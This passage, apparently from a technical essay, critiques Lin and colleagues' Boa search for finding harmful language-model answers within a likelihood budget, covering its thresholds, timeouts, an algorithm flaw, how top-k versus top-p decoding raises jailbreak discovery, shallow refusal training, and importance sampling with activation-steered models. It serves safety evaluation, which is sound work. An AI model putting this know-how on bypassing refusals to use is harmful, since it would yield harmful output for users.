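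Suppose a model responds to a prompt with one fixed refusal 99 percent of the time. A million harmful answers of the same length, which could be different wordings of the same instructions, share the remaining 1 percent equally, so each has a likelihood of 10⁻⁸. L_n is then 0.98, and with a budget of 10⁻⁴ the threshold is 0.000098. Each harmful answer is almost 10,000 times less likely than the threshold requires, so the oracle correctly returns Unsat even though 1 percent of draws are harmful.

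The oracle can return Unsat even when a model usually gives harmful answers. Suppose that, in the model with one answer of probability 0.1 and the rest at 10⁻²⁰ each, the likely answer is a refusal and all the others are harmful. Every harmful answer falls below the threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the oracle returns Unsat, although the model gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a model's answers to another prompt are extremely varied, each with a likelihood of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and only one possible answer is harmful, with a likelihood of 10⁻⁴³. The threshold is 10⁻⁴⁴, so the oracle returns Sat. Sampling a billion answers a second would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years on average to produce the harmful one.

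| Answers to the prompt | L_n | Threshold at budget 10⁻⁴ | Likeliest harmful answer | Oracle | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal at 0.99, a million harmful answers at 10⁻⁸ | 0.98 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | Unsat | 0.01 |
| Harmless answers at about 10⁻⁴⁰, one harmful answer at 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴³ | Sat | 10⁻⁴³ |

Lin and colleagues interpret a budget of 10⁻⁴ as covering harmful answers that may appear "once every 10,000 generations", which they consider plausible given how many queries a deployed model handles. Neither row of the table fits that reading. An answer exactly at the threshold appears with probability ε × L_n, which equals ε only if L_n is 1, and then the model always gives the same answer. Lin and colleagues also tested a budget of 1, which on their reading would mean that harmful answers appear in every generation. The actual condition is only that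 one harmful answer is as likely as the average for its length, which for a long answer may be 10⁻¹⁶ or less.

A budget can be read as a rate if harmful answers are as varied as the ordinary answers used to set L_n. Suppose the ordinary requests have N equally likely answers, so that L_n = 1/N. On a harmful request, the model starts to comply with probability 10⁻⁴ and then chooses among N equally likely harmful answers. Each has a likelihood of 10⁻⁴/N, exactly at the threshold, and together they have a probability of 10⁻⁴. If harmful answers are more varied than the ordinary ones, the oracle can miss frequent harm, and if they are less varied, it can flag harm that is much rarer than the budget suggests.

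Plain sampling handles both rows of the table correctly because it measures the total probability. With 300 draws, a tester has a 95 percent chance of seeing harm from the model with a million harmful wordings, and no feasible number of draws will produce the answer whose probability is 10⁻⁴³. In the slides for their conference talk, Lin and colleagues object that finite sampling can never establish safety, citing a harmful answer that appears at sample 1,431. They are right that no number of harmless samples proves that no harmful answer exists. But harmless samples can put an upper limit on the probability of harm, which an Unsat result does not do even if the oracle is perfect. If the first 1,430 samples were all harmless, a tester who had planned to stop there could have said with 95 percent confidence that the probability of harm was below 0.21 percent.

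If the oracle returns Sat, the harm probability is at least the likelihood of the witness. Nazeri and colleagues build on this by adding the likelihoods of many harmful answers from the same tree, which gives a lower bound on the harm probability rather than a verdict about one answer.

### A yardstick from harmless prompts

By definition, L_n depends on the prompt under test, but Lin and colleagues measured it on other prompts in their experiments. They sampled answers to harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, and recorded the probabilities at each token position. They used these measurements to set the thresholds for harmful requests.

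Measuring L_n on harmless prompts makes a large difference for the prompt with one refusal and a million harmful wordings. That prompt's L_n is 0.98 because the refusal hardly varies. Answers to harmless requests vary more, so their L_n at the same length might be 10⁻¹⁰. The threshold would then fall from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴, and all million harmful answers would count. The lower threshold makes false reassurance less likely, but it also increases the chance of a Sat for an answer that users will probably never see.

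It also repairs a flaw in the definition. Refusals are often short. If the refusal in this example ended after 12 tokens and the harmful answers ran to 200, only the harmful answers would enter L₂₀₀:

L₂₀₀ = (1/0.01) × 1,000,000 × (10⁻⁸)² = 10⁻⁸

The threshold would drop to 10⁻¹² and the verdict would change from Unsat to Sat, only because the refusal became shorter. At lengths that only harmful answers reach, the probability of compliance cancels out of the comparison altogether. Let c(s) = Pr(s)/q_n be the probability of an answer among those that long. The condition Pr(s) ≥ ε × L_n then becomes

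c(s) ≥ ε × Σ c(s)²

and q_n no longer appears. Under the definition as written, a model that complied once in 10³⁰ draws would get the same Sat as one that complied every other time. A yardstick from harmless prompts does not move with the refusals, so a harmful answer's rarity still counts against it.

But L_n differs between models, and so does the threshold. Suppose two models each have a harmful answer with likelihood 10⁻¹², and that L_n on harmless prompts is 10⁻⁶ for one and 10⁻¹⁰ for the other. With a budget of 10⁻⁴, their thresholds are 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴, so only the second model's harmful answer counts. A model that gives more varied answers to harmless prompts therefore has a lower threshold and faces a stricter test. Comparing models at the same budget, one of the uses Lin and colleagues propose, measures this variety as well as safety.

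L_n is also hard to estimate. It is an average of numbers that can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few likely answers determine the result. If one sampled answer has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and nine others have 10⁻²⁰, the average is 10⁻⁶. A tester who missed the likely answer would get 10⁻²⁰.

### How Boa searches

Boa begins with plain sampling, which settles the easy prompts with little compute. It draws ten answers to the prompt with the ordinary decoding method. If the judge labels one of them harmful and that answer's likelihood meets the threshold, the search ends with Sat.

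For the remaining prompts, Boa keeps a queue of partial answers, each with a priority score. It takes the one with the highest score and extends it separately with each token that the decoding method permits. It drops extensions whose likelihood is below the threshold for their length, scores the others, and puts them in the queue. The search stops when Boa finds a harmful answer, the queue is empty, or time runs out. Lin and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per prompt on Nvidia H100 processors.

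Boa uses the score to predict whether a partial answer will turn harmful. It generates up to ten continuations of up to 200 tokens each, and a language model rates each one from 1 to 10 on how fully it carries out the request. The score is the average rating. If any continuation is harmful, the search ends.

When Boa samples trial continuations, it picks each of the first 20 tokens of an answer uniformly from all tokens that stay within the budget, because following the model's probabilities there would mostly lead back to refusals. After that it follows the model's probabilities, which keep the text coherent. Lin and colleagues chose this split because earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Because of the uniform sampling, the share of harmful texts among Boa's trial continuations does not estimate the harm probability.

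In an extra stage before the search, the 2025 version of Boa collected words such as "sorry" and "cannot" from refusals so that it could avoid them. The conference version instead skips the compute-intensive rating step for likely refusals and gives them a very low priority, but it keeps them in the queue because models sometimes refuse and then comply. In one of the paper's examples, a model declines to write a series of posts calling global warming a hoax, then offers a "sample" of what they might look like and writes them.

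Much of the work went into making Boa faster. The refusal filter, larger batches and a cache of earlier ratings raised the average number of texts it could judge per prompt from about 990 to about 9,700.

### What Boa found

Lin and colleagues tested eight models, each with its default decoding method, on 128 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and the chemical and biological part of HarmBench. Their main measure is the jailbreak discovery rate, the share of requests for which the search finds a harmful answer within the budget, which was 10⁻⁴. They compared Boa with plain sampling, which could process as many tokens as Boa had used, and with beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial answers at each step.

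| Model | Plain sampling | Beam search | Boa | Extra prompts, Boa over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% | 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% | 16 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4 |
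| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 4 |

For every model, Boa found harmful answers to more prompts than sampling did. For Llama 3.1 8B it about doubled the number, from 15 prompts to 31. But for six of the eight models, the gain was only three to five prompts out of 128. For Llama 2, for example, an improvement of about 80 percent meant nine prompts instead of five. Both methods involve chance, so a second run could change such small differences.

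Llama 3.1 8B's discovery rate of 24.2 percent means that Boa found at least one qualifying answer for each of 31 prompts. The rate is not a probability of harm, even on average, because some of these answers may be common and others may be too unlikely to appear in any amount of ordinary use. The likelihood of each answer would give a lower bound on the harm probability for its prompt, but Lin and colleagues did not publish these likelihoods.

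The rate also depends on the budget. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 12.5 percent (16 prompts) with a budget of 1, 24.2 percent (31 prompts) with 10⁻⁴ and 31.3 percent (40 prompts) with 10⁻⁸. For a perfect oracle, the rate could never fall as the budget gets smaller, since an answer that clears a high threshold clears every lower one. A search with a time limit has no such guarantee, because a lower threshold also leaves more branches to explore. The search can run out of time before it finds a harmful answer, so the three figures are minimums. The 16 prompts at a budget of 1 are the most worrying, because each has a harmful answer at least as likely as the average answer of that length to a harmless request.

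#### Prompts from published attacks

The tests described so far ran Boa on plain requests. Lin and colleagues also ran it on prompts reworked by existing attack methods, and compared its results with those of greedy decoding. The attack methods were TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get it past another, and AdvPrefix with GCG, which optimizes part of the prompt mathematically.

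| Model and attack | Greedy answer harmful | Boa finds a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, TAP | 13.3% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1, AdvPrefix with GCG | 25.0% | 39.1% |

For Qwen 3, this is a rise from 17 prompts to 60. Lin and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on greedy decoding severely underestimate attacks, and that many attacks that seemed to fail had left several decoding paths to a harmful answer. Greedy decoding does underestimate attacks, but the comparison is between a single greedy answer and a ten-minute search, so it does not show how much of the gap plain random sampling would have closed.

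Comparing results across the experiments helps to separate the effect of the attack from that of the search. With Qwen 3, Boa found harmful answers for 21.1 percent of plain requests, a higher rate than the TAP prompts achieved under greedy decoding. When Boa was also used on the TAP prompts, the rate rose to 46.9 percent. For Llama 3.1, AdvPrefix with GCG raised the rate under Boa from 24.2 to 39.1 percent, if the attack test also used the 8B version. The attacks made harmful answers easier to find, and this is clearest when the same search is used on both plain requests and attack prompts.

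#### A model trained to resist attacks

Boa can also test defences. Lin and colleagues applied it to a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's internal activations and train it to behave safely anyway. Boa found no harmful answers under default decoding, but found them for three of the 128 prompts (2.3 percent) under top-k sampling with k = 5. The top-k result matters more because other models did much worse under top-k sampling, as the next section describes.

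Lin and colleagues take these results as evidence that the defence works at many depths of the tree. They are good evidence that harmful answers became harder for Boa to find. But a discovery rate of 0 percent only means that no search found a harmful answer before it finished or ran out of time.

### Searches that ran out of time

Lin and colleagues report that timeouts ranged from 41.4 percent of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B to 69.5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. This range cannot cover all eight models, because Boa found harmful answers for 122 of Vicuna's 128 prompts, so at most six could have timed out. For the two Llama models, the number of Unsat results can be calculated by subtracting the timeouts and the prompts with harmful answers from the total.

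| Model | Sat | Timeout | Unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 89 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 53 | 58 |

For the smaller model, Boa found a harmful answer for 24.2 percent of prompts. It completed the search without finding one for only eight prompts, so nearly all of the remaining 75.8 percent are undecided.

The cause is how much the answers branch. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.33 candidate tokens per step, and its refusals averaged about 23 tokens. The 70B model averaged 1.77 candidates per step, with refusals of about 12 tokens. That gives roughly 280 million paths (2.33²³) for the smaller model and fewer than 1,000 (1.77¹²) for the larger one. In ten minutes, Boa reached a depth of about 23 tokens in the smaller model's tree and 17 in the larger one's.

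These depths are enough to reach the end of many refusals, but harmful answers are usually much longer. If a compliant branch stays open, a complete search would have to follow all its variations for hundreds of tokens. The 58 Unsat results for the 70B model therefore probably come from prompts on which top-p sampling removed almost everything except refusals.

### What Unsat means

Anyone with the same model can easily check a Sat by recomputing the witness's likelihood and reading the text to see whether the judge was right. Lin and colleagues stress that an Unsat is a weaker result. In 2025 they called it provisional, because it meant only that the search had found nothing in the time allowed. The conference version labels unfinished searches Timeout instead. It calls Unsat definitive within the search conducted, but not a guarantee that no harmful answer exists anywhere. However, its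 discussion of the results says that a search that exhausts all paths does guarantee that no harmful answer exists within the likelihood budget.

The printed algorithm returns the same empty result whether the queue is empty or the time is up, so a tester has to record separately which of the two happened.

Researchers who verify other kinds of neural networks use "unsatisfiable" (Unsat) more strictly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which each task defines what counts as a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" means that the program has proved that none exists. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. Under such rules, a program should report Unsat only if its method could not have missed a counterexample.

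#### A harmful answer that the search drops

Boa's printed algorithm can miss answers that qualify under the oracle's definition. It drops a partial answer if its likelihood is below the threshold for its current length, but the definition applies the threshold only to the complete answer. Because the threshold usually falls as answers get longer, a partial answer that is too unlikely now may qualify later if the rest of it is nearly certain.

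To see the problem, suppose answers to harmless requests have two equally likely tokens at every step, so L_n = 2⁻ⁿ, and the budget is 10⁻⁴. On a harmful request, the model's first token is compliant with probability 10⁻⁵, and the 19 tokens that complete the harmful answer each have probability 0.99. All other answers are refusals. The decoder samples at temperature 1 without truncation.

| Tokens so far | Likelihood of the harmful text | Threshold | Result of the test |
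|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Not applied to first tokens |
| 2 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Dropped |
| 4 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Would have passed |
| 20 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Would have passed |

The complete answer is about 87,000 times more likely than the threshold requires, so the correct verdict is Sat. Boa puts all permitted first tokens in the queue without testing them, but it drops the branch leading to this answer at the second token. After it works through the refusals, the queue is empty and it returns Unsat. Only the ten plain samples at the start could have found the answer, with a chance of about one in 12,000.

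The algorithm's line for this test uses the wrong symbol for the partial answer, evidently by mistake. The scoring procedure contains the same test with the right symbol, and the paper's diagram shows Boa discarding tokens that violate the budget. The released code may behave differently from the printed algorithm.

As printed, the algorithm explores only answers that stay within the probability budget at every step from the second token onwards, although Lin and colleagues write that it would eventually explore every answer within the budget. It can therefore miss answers with an unlikely opening followed by fluent, predictable text. Such answers would be expected if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, and Boa chooses early tokens uniformly to find them.

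The repair is simple but would slow the search. Adding tokens can never raise the likelihood of a text, so a program can safely drop a partial answer if its likelihood is below the lowest threshold for any length it could still reach. With a limit of 20 tokens in the example, the cut-off would be 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ at every step. The search would keep far more branches open, so timeouts, already the most common outcome for Llama 3.1 8B, would become more frequent.

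To save time, Boa applies top-p sampling to the 512 most probable tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Lin and colleagues consider this sound in practice because the usual top-p sets fit within 512 tokens. When a set is larger, Boa does not search some of the answers that the real decoder can produce, so its queue can be empty before every possible answer has been checked.

### Proof or falsification

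In their closing discussion, Lin and colleagues describe Boa in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They suggest that an organization could use it before deployment to prove that no jailbreak exists above a probability of 10⁻⁶ for a given set of prompts. A few paragraphs later they call it "a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier", which means that an unsuccessful search does not prove safety and that the results are lower bounds on how vulnerable a model is. They take the second view in their conference poster, where they say that a successful search proves a jailbreak exists but a failed one shows coverage, not safety.

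The experiments and the algorithm support the second description. Most searches on Llama 3.1 8B did not finish, and even a finished search can miss a qualifying answer.

A complete search can prove whether any harmful answer has a likelihood of at least 10⁻⁶, provided that the threshold is fixed and not relative to length. With a fixed threshold, a program can safely drop any partial answer that falls below it. At any length, at most a million partial answers can have a likelihood of one in a million or more, because their likelihoods add up to no more than 1. A search of all answers up to 200 tokens would therefore have to examine at most 200 million partial answers that meet the threshold, and usually far fewer.

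But such a proof would be weak evidence of safety. It would not cover most long answers, and it would also hold for the prompt with a million harmful wordings, even though one draw in 100 from that prompt is harmful.

Lin and colleagues mention that an unfinished search could also guarantee that it has explored all paths up to a certain depth or a certain share of the total probability. The share of probability is more useful because it can limit the harm probability. If complete answers that are harmless account for 99.9 percent of the total, the harm probability is at most 0.1 percent, whatever the remaining answers contain. The averages they report for Boa's coverage are depths in tokens, which do not translate into such a limit.

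## How the decoding method changes the result

When Lin and colleagues ran Boa on Llama 3.1 8B with its default decoding method, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and temperature 0.6, the search found a harmful answer for 24 percent of the 128 prompts. With the same model, prompts and judge, but top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90 percent, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Huang, Gupta and colleagues had already shown in October 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone can make open models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

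A discovery rate does not measure how often the model gives harmful answers, so this jump does not show that they became more frequent.

### Which openings survive

Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request in five ways. Four openings are refusals, with probabilities 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.0098. The fifth is compliant, with probability 0.0002, and always leads to a harmful answer.

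| Decoding method | Probability of the compliant opening |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 0.0002 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 5 | 0.0002 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-k of 5 | 0.0000008 |
| Temperature 2, top-k of 5 | 0.0098 |
| Temperature 2, top-p of 0.9 | 0 |

Top-p removes the compliant opening, even at temperature 2, because the refusals alone reach a total probability of 0.9. Top-k with k = 5 keeps five openings, however improbable the fifth is. In this example, harm is therefore possible only under top-k, where its probability grows more than 12,000-fold between temperature 0.6 and temperature 2.

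At any step where one token holds more than 90 percent of the probability, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 always picks that token, while top-k sampling with k above 1 leaves a small chance of picking another and departing from the refusal. Over a long refusal, these small chances add up.

### Why the first tokens matter

In many models, the first few tokens largely determine whether the whole answer is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96 percent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests, but to only 2 to 16 percent when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. Even a model without safety training can continue a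 refusal, so safety training only has to make the model start one. The probabilities that the two models gave to the tokens of harmful answers differed mostly for the first few tokens.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training has this effect. Even before training, the model predicts the rest of a refusal well once the refusal has begun. Training has little to correct there, so it mostly changes the predictions for the early tokens. The paper's proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but stayed well short of certainty, so the proof describes an idealized model.

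If safety training works mainly on the opening of an answer, little steers the model back to refusing once the decoder has drawn a compliant opening. But newer experiments show that answers often depart from the usual opening without becoming harmful. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2, using requests that the model refuses under greedy decoding. Within four tokens, 43 percent of the answers had departed from the greedy opening. Yet 93 percent of the answers to JailbreakBench requests at this temperature were coherent refusals, so most of the answers with a different opening must have refused in other words. The researchers could also predict almost perfectly, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, before the model had produced any tokens.

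The depth of the effect also depends on the training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of training examples suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the request before answering, in which the effect of training is spread over the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal recognition of harm persists and even strengthens through an answer, although the ordinary answer tokens reveal little of it. Training therefore often produces shallow refusals, but there is no reason to expect them in every model.

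### What a discovery rate above 90 percent means

Much as in the five-opening example, Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to top-p filtering out nearly everything except strong refusals, while top-k keeps k tokens however unlikely they are. They conclude that top-p shows how strongly a model concentrates its probability on refusals, and top-k shows which alternatives exist.

Knowing that a model can give a harmful answer is little help in estimating how often it does. In the example, the compliant opening has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice what a likelihood budget of 10⁻⁴ requires. If the rest of the harmful answer is about as predictable as a harmless one, a perfect search under top-k of 5 would return Sat. If 116 of the 128 prompts were like this, the discovery rate would be 91 percent, but each of those 116 requests would get a harmful answer only about once in 5,000 tries.

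The real probabilities may be much higher. Lin and colleagues write that some prompts produced harmful answers as soon as they changed the settings, and Boa starts with ten ordinary samples. With a harm probability of 0.0002, ten samples would include a harmful answer only about once in 500 attempts. If those ten samples were enough to find harmful answers for many prompts under top-k, such answers are probably common for those prompts. The discovery rate doesn't separate these prompts from the ones that needed the search.

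The same budget can also give different thresholds, because the yardstick L_n depends on the decoding method. If top-k makes ordinary answers more varied, it lowers the threshold that a harmful answer has to meet. Part of a rise in discovery could come from this lower threshold.

None of the eight default configurations that Lin and colleagues tested uses top-k alone. Four use only top-p, and the other four combine the two, so top-p still removes unlikely openings. The result above 90 percent came from top-k alone, which someone would therefore have to choose deliberately. Even with top-k, the model with latent adversarial training had a low rate of harmful answers.

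### How often sampled answers change

Counting sampled answers gives more direct evidence about frequency. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers per prompt at three temperatures. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of these prompts that got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

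| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |

These figures overstate the danger for two reasons. First, some of the refused prompts were harmless, and an answer that is not a refusal is not always harmful. Second, Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, so sampling could only lower the refusal rate. On all 2,000 prompts of the largest benchmark, including those the model answered, the share of Llama's answers with the expected behaviour fell only from 83.8 percent at temperature 1 to 82.4 percent at temperature 2.

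The harm probability can rise with temperature and then fall again, because high temperatures can produce gibberish, and a judge that requires usable harmful content would find very little in it. With Llama's default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues found that 70.5 percent of the answers were degenerate text at temperature 1.5, and almost all were at temperature 2. They had to use a different cut-off rule for Llama to get readable answers.

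*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that had received additional safety training. Attack success generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one benchmark attack success rose markedly once temperature exceeded 0.8. Boa's results suggest instead that top-k matters most. Both can be right, because a success rate depends on how often harmful answers occur, whereas Boa needs only one that meets the threshold.

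Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt at two temperatures and got no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. This fits the mechanism, but the counts are weak evidence. If both runs had the same number of samples and the same harm probability, all four harmful answers would fall in the second run by chance one time in 16.

### Does safety training overfit to the default?

For 30 of the 128 prompts, Boa found no harmful answer under Llama 3.1 8B's default decoding setting but found one under every alternative. Lin and colleagues think this supports a hypothesis they credit to Huang and colleagues, that safety training overfits to default decoding. They argue that developers probably use the default settings during training and then confirm the model's safety under the same settings.

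A simpler explanation is that the default settings, a low temperature combined with top-p, remove most unlikely openings, and almost any looser setting restores some of them. This would happen even if the default settings had played no part in training. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning scores a model on its own answers, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings that training could correct. That problem would arise at most training temperatures.

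Unfinished searches also explain some of the pattern. Under the default, Boa completed its search without finding harm for only eight prompts, so it ran out of time on at least 22 of the 30. One alternative was top-p of 0.8. At the same temperature, top-p of 0.9 permits every token that 0.8 does, so any harmful answer possible at 0.8 is also possible at 0.9. If Boa finds one only at 0.8, a likely reason is that the smaller tree takes less time to search.

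If training has overfitted the model to the default decoding settings, the average probability of harm should be lowest there and rise on both sides, including at more restrictive settings. Harm should usually keep falling as the settings become more restrictive if the default is merely cautious. Sampling answers to the same prompts over a grid of settings could distinguish the two explanations. A stronger test would be to train copies of one model that differ only in the decoding settings used during safety training, and check whether the safest setting moves accordingly. Until someone runs such tests, overfitting remains a plausible hypothesis with little evidence that specifically supports it.

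### Greedy decoding on a shared server

Greedy decoding would avoid these problems if it always gave each prompt a single answer, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Horace He and others investigated the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In their test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers.

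In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, He and colleagues attribute the differences between answers to the varying load on the server, which changes the batch size and so the order and rounding of the calculations. They found that a more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so change the rounding, is not the main cause. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Howard and colleagues found a related problem on their own machines. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, greedy answers could change depending on which earlier calculations were still in memory.

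Rounding shifts the scores only slightly, so it hardly affects the harm probability under random sampling. Under greedy decoding, a slight shift can replace a refusal with compliance if the two openings have almost equal scores. The harm probability then lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how busy the server is. Answers collected within the same minute may share the same conditions. If they do, they are not independent and the usual confidence intervals do not apply.

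### What users can still change

Providers have been reducing users' control over these settings. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) set either temperature or top-p, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should now leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. Reasoning is always on. Users also cannot write the beginning of the model's answer, which rules out the most direct way around an opening refusal.

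According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use temperature, top-p and token probabilities only when "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it replies, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their users cannot change temperature or top-p, and outside testers cannot get the token probabilities needed to run a search like Boa's.

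Users of these models can still choose the effort level, which affects the reasoning before a reply and so can affect the probability of a harmful answer. A tester should therefore record it as part of the decoding method, like the temperature.

Some services accept a setting and then ignore it. OpenRouter, a reseller, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Someone who compared temperature 0.2 with temperature 1 there would be running the same test twice, and might conclude that the model is equally safe at both. Testers can check for this by sending the same open-ended prompt several times with top-k set to 1. If the answers differ within the first few words, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

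### Which setting to test

When a service fixes the decoding settings, the tester should sample with those settings, because results from other settings would not apply directly to the people who use the service. The tester should repeat the test if the provider changes the settings, and should run it at each effort level that users can choose.

When a service lets users change the decoding settings, an estimate made at the default settings applies only to users who keep them. Someone trying to get a harmful answer can pick the allowed settings most likely to produce one. The tester should therefore sample across the allowed range, including its extremes, and report the highest estimate alongside the one for the default. If the highest estimate is much higher than the default's, the provider can narrow the range without retraining the model.

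Anyone with a model's weights can change its decoding settings. Results at the default setting are still useful for comparing models and for applications that keep the default. Results across a range of settings are more informative for developers who choose their own, such as a high temperature for creative writing. The argument for testing the worst setting is that nobody can prevent its use. This test shows how much harm is possible without changing the model, but a determined person with the weights could do more harm by retraining it. Qi and colleagues raised the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5 to 87.9 percent with six training steps on 100 examples.

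"The worst setting" means little unless testers specify which settings they considered. The worst setting can also differ between prompts. Greedy decoding is safe in the five-opening example, but it is the worst choice when the most probable opening is compliant and leads to harm. Using a single worst setting for a whole benchmark can therefore miss prompts that are more dangerous under another setting.

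Testing several settings requires more samples. If all n answers at each of ten settings are harmless, the 95 percent upper limits on the harm probability must be about 5.3/n each to hold for all ten settings together, compared with 3/n for a single setting. Choosing the worst of ten results also exaggerates the risk. If the harm probability is 0.001 at every setting and the tester draws 1,000 answers at each, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one setting will produce three or more harmful answers, giving an estimate at least three times the true probability. To publish a figure for the worst setting, a tester should draw new answers at that setting and base the estimate on those alone.

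## Estimating very small probabilities from few samples

Plain sampling takes about three million harmless answers to show that one prompt's harm probability is below one in a million. Importance sampling can take far fewer samples. The tester draws answers from a second model that often gives harmful answers, then corrects for the difference between that model and the one being tested. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have long used the technique to estimate the probability of rare losses and failures.

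### Reweighting answers from another model

The second model is known as the proposal. Let Q(r) be the probability that it gives the answer r to the prompt, and Pr(r) the probability that the tested model does. Multiplying and dividing by Q(r) leaves the harm probability p unchanged:

p = Σ_r Pr(r) × J(x, r) = Σ_r Q(r) × [Pr(r) / Q(r)] × J(x, r)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. A harmless answer contributes zero, and a harmful one contributes its weight, w(r) = Pr(r)/Q(r). If the proposal gives some harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the tested model does, each appearance counts as 1/2,000. With n answers drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

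p̂ = (1/n) × Σ_i w(rᵢ) × J(x, rᵢ)

Each term has an expected value of exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true harm probability. This requires Q(r) to be above zero for every harmful answer r that the tested model can give. If the proposal can never produce one of these answers, the estimate leaves out that answer's probability, however many samples are drawn. Angell and colleagues set the stricter requirement that the proposal can produce every answer the tested model can, but this isn't necessary, because harmless answers contribute nothing to the estimate.

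The choice of proposal determines the variance:

Variance of p̂ = (1/n) × [ Σ_r Pr(r)² × J(x, r) / Q(r) − p² ]

The variance of the estimate falls to zero for one proposal, Q(r) = Pr(r) × J(x, r) / p. This proposal gives only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model gives them. Every weight then equals p, so one sample gives the harm probability exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but real proposals should imitate it by producing harmful answers often and keeping the different harmful answers in the right proportions.

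Take a prompt with a harm probability of 0.0001 and a proposal that gives harmful answers 20 percent of the time, each with a weight of 0.0005. The expected estimate is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, as it should be. With 500 samples, the relative standard errors are

Importance sampling: √((1 − 0.2) / (500 × 0.2)) = 0.089, or about 9 percent

Plain sampling: √((1 − 0.0001) / (500 × 0.0001)) = 4.47, or about 450 percent

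Plain sampling would find no harmful answers in 95 percent of such tests. It would need about 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to match the 9 percent error. The gain is this large because all the weights in the example are equal, which never happens with real models.

### An altered copy of the tested model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by changing the tested model's internal activations while it runs, so that it refuses less. This requires no retraining. A stronger change makes harmful answers more frequent, but it also makes the altered model less like the original, so the importance weights become more uneven. Two adjustments make the proposal more like the original.

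One is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token, with a share α for the original:

Q(token) = (1 − α) × Q_altered(token) + α × P(token)

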